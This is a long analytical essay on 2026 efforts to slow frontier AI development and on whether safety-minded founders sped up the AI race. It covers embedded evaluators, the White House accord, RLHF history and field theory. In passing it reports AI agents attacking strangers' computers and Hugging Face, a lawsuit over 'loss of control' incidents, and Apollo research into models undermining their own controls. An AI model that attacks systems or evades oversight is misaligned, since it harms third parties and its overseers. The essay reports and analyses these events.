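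Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when outside campaigners asked for one. He wrote that the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it fits badly with what Anthropic said at the time. In 2022 it had held Claude back partly to use it for safety research, and it justified building frontier models by saying that safety researchers needed them. In his essay, Amodei also values extra time for public debate, which a pause in 2023 would have provided.

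The other chief executives answered quickly. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would have evaluators with employee-like access too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor. In the interviews a year earlier, 17 of the 25 researchers had expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves.

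Mark Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. He gave the example of Meta delaying its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can fix a faulty product without its rivals' help, but a delay at one company changes little if the danger comes from all of them moving faster than anyone can understand their models.

President Trump refused to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman as suggesting in reply that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Its suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety but also continued restrictions on exports to it.

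On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. Trump could accept external evaluation, which was part of Amodei's plan, without changing his mind about speed, because it slows a company down only if somebody acts on the findings.

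### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had begun working inside the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

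METR's right to publish was harder to settle. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic gave way on much of this. It cannot veto METR's findings, though it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a non-profit checking part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

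Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for the state, which can punish the bank, while Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. METR's main power is to embarrass the company, which could still matter to a business that promotes itself as focused on safety and now has public shareholders.

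OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For example, METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work.

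These are serious projects with competent people, but they are narrower than what Altman promised, so OpenAI has not yet met his pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them and notes that OpenAI connected them to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. By December, Mowshowitz thought neither company was giving the full access it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has secrets to protect.

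### The November proposals

At the end of November, Amodei turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for a US law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that under such a law, the government could block models it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

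Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. If each generation of models takes six months to produce, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent, but it would double a cycle that AI had cut to two weeks. The rule therefore slows development most when a runaway is most likely, though researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The law Amodei wants would make everyone wait four to six times as long as Anthropic now waits alone, which suggests roughly how much of the delay he thinks a company can accept while its rivals carry on.

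Critics wanted more than slower development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly because he thinks others would cheat or because he wants the technology soon.

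The table sorts the main promises and proposals by whose cooperation they need.

| Promise or proposal | Depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone | METR at work since October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI alone | Four narrower projects agreed |
| Six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | Delay under way, wait announced |
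| New safeguards before training resumes | OpenAI alone | Some training probably under way |
| Evaluators under the White House accord | Each of the six signatories | Anthropic and OpenAI have begun |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Rivals, and governments for some agreements | Still a proposal |
| Longer waits and a power to block models | US government | Still a proposal |
| Tools or limits that cover all countries | Several governments | A US–China hotline for AI incidents |

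Almost all the measures the companies have taken are ones they can adopt or abandon without anyone else's agreement. In February, for example, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

### Purpose, position or pressure

The founders may be returning to their original purpose. In his November essay, Amodei repeats that Anthropic exists to lower the risk from the entire industry, but this is weak evidence because a chief executive can easily say it. The timing of his arguments is better evidence. He had published an essay in June, before the summer's incidents, along with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha adds that Amodei was already making such arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. The interviews from 2025 also show that people in the companies feared self-improving AI before it became a public scandal.

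A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies want to stay ahead. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and asks why the industry should police itself. A limit on speed tends to keep companies in the order they were in when it began. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have written this to reassure competitors, but a company in the lead would also want such an arrangement.

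The replies only partly fit this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, were in favour, and Zuckerberg, who was behind, was against. But Musk and Hassabis, who were also behind, expressed support. Their support committed them to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes this point about Musk's three words.

The companies were also under legal and public pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", at about the time OpenAI announced its evaluators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. A company that expects new rules has good reason to propose its own first.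 But Altman had promised evaluators two months before the lawsuit, and the president was pushing the companies to go faster. Pressure explains OpenAI's behaviour better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic was already asking for binding rules in June and says that no incident caused its latest delay.

The fear is very probably genuine, and predates the pressure. The pressure and the incidents help explain why the companies acted when they did. Their wish to keep their positions helps explain why they acted mainly on inspection, which burdens them less than slowing down would.

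Later events may give better evidence of the companies' motives. If Anthropic delayed a model while a rival was about to overtake it, and no lawsuit or accident had forced the delay, that would be hard to explain except by its founders' purpose. Lobbying could also be evidence. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly affects the leading companies, while a duty to house a team of evaluators burdens small companies more. If the leaders defend the evaluators but let the waiting period drop out of a bill, they are probably protecting their position. Apollo's project at OpenAI should end around March 2027, and if OpenAI lets it lapse once Congress and California lose interest, pressure was probably the main reason for it. California's lawsuit might reveal more than any of these, because Musk's case made the founders' private emails from 2015 to 2018 public, and this one could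 do the same for private messages about the decisions of 2026.

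## Whether the founders' worry caused the race

A common charge against DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is that their founders' fear of AI started the race that some of them now want to slow. The founders usually answer that others would have done the same without them. The dispute involves three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Worry about AI led the founders to start their companies. Private messages can support this, and so can decisions that cost the founders money or influence.
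- These companies sped up the development of AI. The evidence is what they did before anyone else, and how their competitors reacted.
- Without them, others would have done the same at about the same time. Nobody can rerun history, so the best evidence comes from laboratories whose founders did not share the fear.

Worry was clearly one of the founders' motives. Legg described the danger before DeepMind existed, Altman wrote about it before he had a model to sell, and Anthropic kept Claude off the market in 2022. Curiosity, ambition and distrust of Google were also motives, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Worry alone was not enough to speed up the technology. The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build a self-improving AI and came nowhere near doing so. Its fears could speed up the technology only once people with money and a talent for machine learning shared them.

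### From the safety circle to the laboratories

In early 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and suggested that he might one day earn a Nobel Peace Prize for it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a blog post that seems to repeat a press article, reports the remark and suggests that Altman may have been trolling. Yudkowsky had recently said on a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was founded.

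Altman supported his claim by crediting Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The point about DeepMind is well supported, because Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, their first investor. But "than anyone else" is an exaggeration, since the scientists who made neural networks work did far more. Altman may have enjoyed telling Yudkowsky, a fierce critic, that he had helped.

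DeepMind then gave other worried people a reason to start OpenAI, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. OpenAI's founders seem to have overestimated how close DeepMind was to AGI. In a February 2016 email published by OpenAI, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" increased every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though it might not pass 50 per cent. DeepMind had built nothing of the kind by 2019. People who overestimate a competitor will hurry more than they need to, which may make the competitor hurry too.

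Thiel also advised OpenAI after ChatGPT's release, when the company was considering five or six other projects and nearly changed course, according to Exame's *O conselho do cofundador do PayPal que fez a OpenAI apostar tudo* (2026). Altman recalled that Thiel compared the chatbot to Google's search box and told him to focus on what was working. This was ordinary business advice, unrelated to safety. A shared fear had brought investors and founders together, but they could later use those connections for other purposes.

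Skilled people were also scarce. In his first email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman guessed that a new project could attract many of the "top ~50" researchers. If so few people mattered, a laboratory could change the pace of the field by hiring a dozen of them and giving them enough computers. Hiring researchers Google wanted could also slow Google a little, but those researchers would still be working on AGI.

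### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two later companies came from similar fears. One was xAI, which Musk launched in July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". He presented this goal as a safety plan, because he thought an AI that was curious about the universe would keep humanity around as an interesting part of it. The argument is weak, since an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as people do with laboratory mice. Musk also said he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but did not think that was realistic. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety became an adviser to the company.

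xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024 and another $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX took it over the following month. It had built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 processors, in a matter of months. The founder's fear did not make the company especially careful. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI released a more powerful version within days.

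By May 2026 SpaceX had agreed to supply Anthropic with computing from the first Colossus site. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, 2026) lists the announcements alongside a joke congratulating Anthropic for feasting on the computers of its "fallen enemy". xAI was still among the leading companies in September, when it signed the White House accord with the others. But Musk had started xAI as an alternative to the existing laboratories, and it became another competitor and a supplier to one of them.

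Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They promised not to let product cycles distract them, and said their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to make their systems more capable as fast as possible, while keeping safety ahead.

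The company raised $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Meta tried to buy it, Sutskever refused, and Meta then hired Gross. By the end of 2025 the company still had no product.

Safe Superintelligence is therefore an exception. Its founders were worried and well funded, but it has released no product like ChatGPT for competitors to respond to. It can still hasten AGI if its research succeeds, and it takes scientists and processors that others might use more slowly or carefully. But so far it has probably done much less than xAI to speed up the race, even though Sutskever is at least as worried as Musk. How much a laboratory speeds up the race seems to depend more on what it releases and how much it builds than on how worried its founders are.

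The founders of both companies also reasoned as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had. They judged the existing laboratories untrustworthy or distracted, and started their own.

### Laboratories that began for other reasons

Google Brain began in 2011, only a year after DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng wanted to see what neural networks could do with Google's computers. In 2012 their team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on images from YouTube videos, and it learned to detect cats even though no one had labelled the images. Ng later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Google Brain's researchers also helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and published it in 2017.

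Facebook, now Meta, opened its laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Safety advocates may have hardened his opinion. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), written by one such advocate, says that many fellow advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and partly blames them for the poor quality of his later statements on AI risk. This is one person's memory, and LeCun also has technical reasons for his view. If it is accurate, safety advocates made Meta's laboratory, which they had not started, less willing to listen to them.

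In 2023, three researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris and raised €105 million within weeks. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou the same year with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and has described his motive as curiosity about AGI. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to o1 on many tests.

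Google Brain and Meta's laboratory show that rich companies would have spent heavily on neural networks even if nobody had feared AGI. Mistral and DeepSeek are much weaker evidence of this, because their founders started them after seeing ChatGPT, and may have done so because OpenAI had shown that language models work and that investors would pay for them. DeepSeek is partly an exception, since High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's best processors by 2021, before ChatGPT but after GPT-3.

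Character.AI is a better test for chatbots. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had helped build a chatbot called Meena at Google, which would not release it to the public. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start Character.AI. It opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Its founders wanted to entertain and help people and were not motivated by worry about AI risk, so people without that worry were able and willing to release a chatbot. But it was ChatGPT, not Character.AI, that made Google's managers rush out a competitor.

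### How much the companies brought forward

In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capability, and Legg said he didn't know. DeepMind had always had a group working on AGI safety, and he hoped its papers had made the subject more respectable. The work had been hard to staff. The first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, agreed to do it only part-time because he feared for his career.

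Patel then asked where AI would be without DeepMind. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg replied. He mentioned that AlphaGo had changed some people's minds, and that DeepMind could take on bigger projects than most university groups. But he thought much of this "would have happened before too long anyway". Researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has a similar one, and other groups also had a lot of money. For example, DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped bring investors into the field in 2012.

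Legg has an obvious interest in this answer, but his point is sound about ideas, if less convincing about money. Two laboratories may discover the same method within weeks of each other, but somebody still has to decide to spend a hundred times as much on it as anyone has before. That decision depends on a few people, and the founders of these companies were unusual in believing that AGI was possible and worth almost any price.

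GPT-3 gives a rough measure of the difference this made. In February 2019, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A year later Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, about eight months earlier.

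The true lead was probably longer than eight months, because GPT-2 had encouraged others to build bigger models and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI before announcing its own model. Without OpenAI, models might have started growing later or grown more slowly. But Microsoft did build a model of its own, so critics go too far when they say nobody else was trying.

Andrews argues in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* that published papers and company filings showed years before ChatGPT that scaling worked. This helps the founders' defence, because any rich company could have read them, but it also raises the question of why so few acted on them. The evidence looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because we now know which papers were right.

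In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he would like to publish a small language model, about as capable as GPT-3, before the British company Stability AI or someone else did. In the email, which Willison quotes on his blog, he added that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email supports the claim that somebody else would have released such a model, but it also shows OpenAI planning to release one sooner because it expected a competitor to do so soon.

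On this evidence, the worried founders probably made powerful language models arrive several months to a few years earlier. The range is wide because each advance made the next one easier to fund, so an eight-month delay in 2020 might have grown longer by 2026.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shows how safety research could speed up product development. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may produce more quiz questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people two of its answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly.

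The method appealed to safety researchers because people often cannot write down exactly what they want, but can recognise it. A known flaw is that people can reward an answer that only looks good. Companies liked the method because it made their models pleasant and useful enough to sell.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Most researchers then thought it impractical to train AI on people's judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect, so hardly anyone was studying the problems that would come next. He hoped to move from the basic method to harder ones, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

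The method spread with the people who knew it. OpenAI and DeepMind produced the 2017 paper together, and its six authors included Legg, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, another author, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first work on using the method with language models, moved to DeepMind. So friends who wanted AI to be safe helped all three companies learn the technique that made chatbots commercially successful.

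Christiano still thought the work was worth doing. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not the top 10, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He thought companies could have got much of the benefit by training models to imitate good conversations, that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, and that avoiding it would only have made later progress more sudden.

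Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to annual AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, and that there was some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

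Both men knew these were guesses, and they probably leave out the largest effect. Alphabet alone expects to spend about as much in 2026 as Habryka's lower estimate for the entire industry at the time. If ChatGPT helped start that growth, its effect was far larger than a few per cent of one year's investment.

Christiano's "few days" estimate also covers only his own work. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by four days, and the effects added up, together they would have brought it forward by more than a year. Christiano conceded in the discussion that critics have a better case against safety-minded people for helping to train language models in the first place.

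Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, wanted to make useful things and would have found a way. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and asked for examples of teams working on RLHF that had no connection to Christiano or his colleagues. Among labs that mainly wanted more capable models, Habryka could find only Anthropic, which had many of the same staff. DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had worked on it.

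A rough test of whether imitation could replace RLHF came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted some users. Commenters suspected that Microsoft had trained it without full RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute, and Habryka was right that RLHF mattered for sales. But the commenters were guessing about the training, and Microsoft's hurry to release the chatbot may also explain its behavior. Christiano's other fallback argument was that GPT-4 would soon have shown the public what AI could do if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 was also OpenAI's, so this argument does not show what would have happened without OpenAI.

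### "Someone will build it anyway"

All these founders relied on the belief that someone would build AGI whatever they did. Critics reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, because a laboratory that acts on it becomes the rival that others fear. A small example with two equally worried laboratories, A and B, shows when the critics are right. Each laboratory can build AGI now or hold back, and the numbers show how good each laboratory thinks each outcome is.

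| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A builds** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both do best if both hold back. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will build. Holding back is then worth 7 to A on average (70 per cent of 10), and building is worth 6.5 (70 per cent of 8 plus 30 per cent of 3), so A holds back. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, holding back is worth 4 and building is worth 5, so A builds. The two options are equal at 40 per cent. If each laboratory thinks the other is more likely than that to build, both build, and what each expected of the other comes true. If each had trusted the other to hold back, both would have held back, and that expectation would have come true instead.

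The result changes if A would rather build alone than have both hold back, for example because it wants the credit or trusts only itself. With 12 in place of 8, A does better by building, whatever it expects B to do, so the belief that someone will build AGI anyway makes no difference to A's decision. Founders who say they build only because others will are therefore describing the first version of the game, in which their belief can help cause what they fear.

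The critics' reply applies only to laboratories that would hold back if they trusted the others. It does not apply to a company that wants better products or a researcher who is curious, and Google Brain and DeepSeek show that such developers exist. Legg thought the incentives would produce them. After reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001, he concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He told Patel that this growth would make any method that could use them increasingly valuable, so somebody would very likely find one.

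That is a good reason to believe someone will build AGI eventually, but the founders also had to decide whether to help it come sooner. Suppose less worried people would build it in 2032 without them, and the founders' companies bring this forward to 2028. "Someone will build it anyway" is true in both cases, but without the founders there are four more years for safety research and for governments to agree on rules. To justify giving up those years, the founders would have to show that having their companies in front makes the outcome safer by more than the extra four years would have.

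## How field theory describes a group that is both challenger and incumbent

Fligstein and McAdam describe challengers as lacking influence in a field and having a different vision of it. The two usually go together, because people who benefit from an arrangement seldom want to replace it. But some people in AI are not simply challengers or incumbents. Anthropic's founders have enormous influence over the industry and say it is moving too fast. A safety researcher at OpenAI has pay and computing power that few university scientists could hope for, but may lose every argument about when to release a model.

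In field theory, a group can be both challenger and incumbent because people can hold different positions in nested fields. This explanation is sensible but a little too convenient, since a sociologist with enough fields to choose from can call anyone a challenger or an incumbent. Fligstein and McAdam also make more definite claims about how newcomers enter a field, how incumbents respond and when a field has really changed, and the three companies are a fair test of those claims.

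### How the newcomers got in

Fligstein and McAdam expect new fields to form close to old ones and to fill with groups that migrate or split off from those older fields. Their example is medicine. Once the biological explanation of disease had prevailed, doctors divided the body among specialties, each with its own organisations for training and practice.

The testing of AI models fits this well. METR developed alongside the frontier laboratories, hired several of its researchers from them, and studies the models they build. Anthropic is a weaker example because its founders went on to train the same kind of model as OpenAI for many of the same customers. Their departure from OpenAI is the best-known split in the industry, but it added a member to an existing field rather than creating a new one.

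Outsiders can also invade a field that already exists. Fligstein and McAdam think they often make the most effective challengers, because the field's conventions do not bind them. Their chances depend on how strong the incumbents are, whether challengers already inside the field join them, and whether the state protects the old order. ChatGPT looks like such an invasion. Google had a chatbot that it would not open to the public, OpenAI had no search business to protect, and no government stood in the way. But OpenAI was an unusual outsider. Its research director had come from Google, and Microsoft, already an incumbent in AI research before OpenAI existed, was financing the challenge to Google by paying for much of OpenAI's computing.

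Incumbents usually respond to a challenger with merger, imitation or co-optation, and Google has tried something like all three. It bought DeepMind, hurried out its own chatbot after ChatGPT and took a large stake in Anthropic. The stake is a doubtful case of co-optation because it carries hardly any votes, but Google now profits when Anthropic does well and has less reason to fight it. Challengers look for niches and take advantage of one another's crises. Anthropic found its niche in tools for programmers. It might also have taken over OpenAI during that company's crisis in 2023, if the merger that some directors discussed had gone ahead.

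In a crisis, incumbents may also bring a challenger into their coalition to head off a wider revolt. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's foundation gave Paul Christiano a seat on its board, and Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and laptops. AI agents had attacked strangers' computers that summer and researchers were resigning in public, so the timing fits Fligstein and McAdam's theory.

### The two halves of a transformation

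A field can go through a crisis without changing much. It counts as transformed only when the balance of power has changed and an "oppositional logic", meaning a rival idea of what the field is for and how its members should behave, has become dominant. Fligstein and McAdam think this is probably the rarest way for a crisis to end. More often the incumbents restore order themselves, with a few concessions, or a powerful outsider such as the state restores it for them.

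Fligstein's *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* describes how both halves came true in American business in the 1980s. Before 1980, the managers of large companies decided which firms became takeover targets. They lost credibility in the weak economy of the 1970s because they failed to deliver growth, profits or higher share prices. The first half came true when outside investors raised money to buy companies and remove their managers, which moved control from managers to investors. The second came true as the investors' justification, that a company exists to raise its share price, became the accepted view and part of corporate law. Managers who disagreed had to act on it anyway, since a low share price invited a takeover.

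The three AI companies have changed who holds power in the field to different degrees. Google was an incumbent in 2010 and still is, partly because it bought DeepMind, so DeepMind's rise did not remake the field. It changed the balance of power inside Google for a few years, when Hassabis ran both of its leading laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic remade the field. Neither existed at the start of 2015, and by 2026 Google was struggling to keep up with them. University groups, which mattered a great deal in 2010, could no longer pay for the largest models. But Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have huge stakes in Anthropic, and all three supply computing. Power has therefore shifted much more among the laboratories than among the firms that own the data centres.

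The second half is harder to judge because the founders brought two unorthodox ideas: that AGI is possible and worth building a company around, and that it might kill everyone, so its builders must be ready to hold back. The first idea has won. Google now aims to reach AGI first, and even founders who were never afraid of AGI, such as DeepSeek's, want to build it.

The second idea has spread without becoming dominant. DeepMind sought independent control over AGI, but Google refused. OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer competitor is missing from its latest statement of principles. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it made a real sacrifice in late 2026 by putting off training its next model by at least six weeks. In the 1980s, a manager who ignored the share price could lose his company. An AI company that ignores the risk of extinction may face embarrassment, and perhaps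 a lawsuit if its agents do damage, but it can still keep its customers and its lead.

A milder form of the idea has become part of the rules. Leading companies publish safety frameworks, and six of them promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. Some of this may be presentation. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had advertised for someone to find the "narrative thread" in its technical safety work, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller AI company, had advertised similar jobs. But a company that does good safety work also has reason to explain it, so the advertisements are weak evidence that the work is for show.

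Fligstein and McAdam list three conditions that make a transformation more likely: an unusually severe shock from outside the field, the defection of some incumbents or their allies, and challengers who act together. There was a shock in late 2026, but it came from the companies' own models, and the theory covers outside shocks more fully. Two of the leading chief executives had asked for limits on speed, which is a partial defection. The challengers were not acting together. MIRI wanted governments to halt the work, while Amodei thought even a pause was undesirable. The incumbents' most powerful potential ally, the president, wanted the companies to go faster.

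### Critics on the inside

Other sociologists have looked more closely at critics who end up inside the organisations they criticise. Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its usual meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor part of the American South. To win over suspicious local interests, the agency gave established farm organisations and agricultural colleges a large say in its farm programme. This protected the agency, but its new partners drew it into opposing other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers, and it weakened its plans to keep the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

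Selznick distinguished between giving critics visible positions and giving them power. An organisation that needs to look legitimate can offer seats and titles, which he called formal co-optation. Organisations share real power, usually more quietly, with people who could seriously harm them. If the AI companies follow this pattern, they would give safety advocates seats but share real power with investors and indispensable employees.

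OpenAI's crisis in 2023 fits Selznick's account very well. The independent directors had the seats and even the legal authority, but Microsoft and the staff won because they could have emptied the company. It is too early to tell whether Christiano's appointment fits. The safety committee he joined can halt a release, but on his own he could do little more to OpenAI than resign in public protest. If the committee ever holds back an important model against the managers' wishes, Selznick's account will look too cynical. Anthropic does not fit the account at all, because nobody took in its founders, who left OpenAI and built an organisation of their own.

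Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist from whom Fligstein and McAdam borrowed much of the idea of a field, called writers, artists and professors the dominated part of the dominant class, because they are privileged and subordinate at once. He based this on the idea that there are several kinds of capital, which *Field or Fields?*, by Zietsma, Groenewegen and colleagues, lists as economic, social, cultural and symbolic. A professor has plenty of cultural capital, such as education and expertise, but much less money than an industrialist. Professors may therefore sympathise with the poor, but Bourdieu thought that a good deal of their struggle was over the value of knowledge relative to money.

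Safety researchers who behaved like Bourdieu's professors would demand more weight for expert judgement without questioning the company's right to build AGI. The employees' letter of July 2026 comes close to this, since it asked for ways to control the pace and did not ask anyone to stop. Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power also comes close. The resignations fit this pattern much less well. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on chips that would make AI faster and cheaper, left because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. People who want their expertise to carry more weight do not usually give up the job in which they use it. Anthropic's founders fit even less well, because they have the expertise, the money and a majority of the votes.

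Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully wrote in 1995 about "tempered radicals", who are committed both to their employer and to a cause at odds with its culture, such as a feminist executive in a company run by men. Tempered radicals look for small wins and learn to put their case in the company's language. They keep friends outside the company, partly to remember what they wanted to change. They often feel lonely and face accusations of hypocrisy from both sides.

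Meyerson and Scully's account describes many safety staff better than Bourdieu's or Selznick's does. These staff share friends and reading with the campaigners outside, and critics in the movement accuse them of helping to build what they fear. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop the next is the sort of small win Meyerson and Scully describe, though outsiders can't tell how hard the staff pushed for it. Sutskever is the obvious exception. He sought a much larger change, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive, and lost his influence.

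Small wins also help some causes more than others. A company that promotes a few more women every year moves steadily closer to equality. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, an AI company's several years of modest precautions might do little good without the one large precaution it refused to take.

### Movements that changed other industries

Activists and companies have changed each other before. In *Activists and Incumbents Structuring Change*, van Wijk, Stam and colleagues (2013) followed the campaign for sustainable tourism among Dutch firms that sell package holidays abroad, from 1980 to 2005. They listed the conferences, publications, joint projects and other events through which people tried to change the industry, and mapped who was connected to whom through these events.

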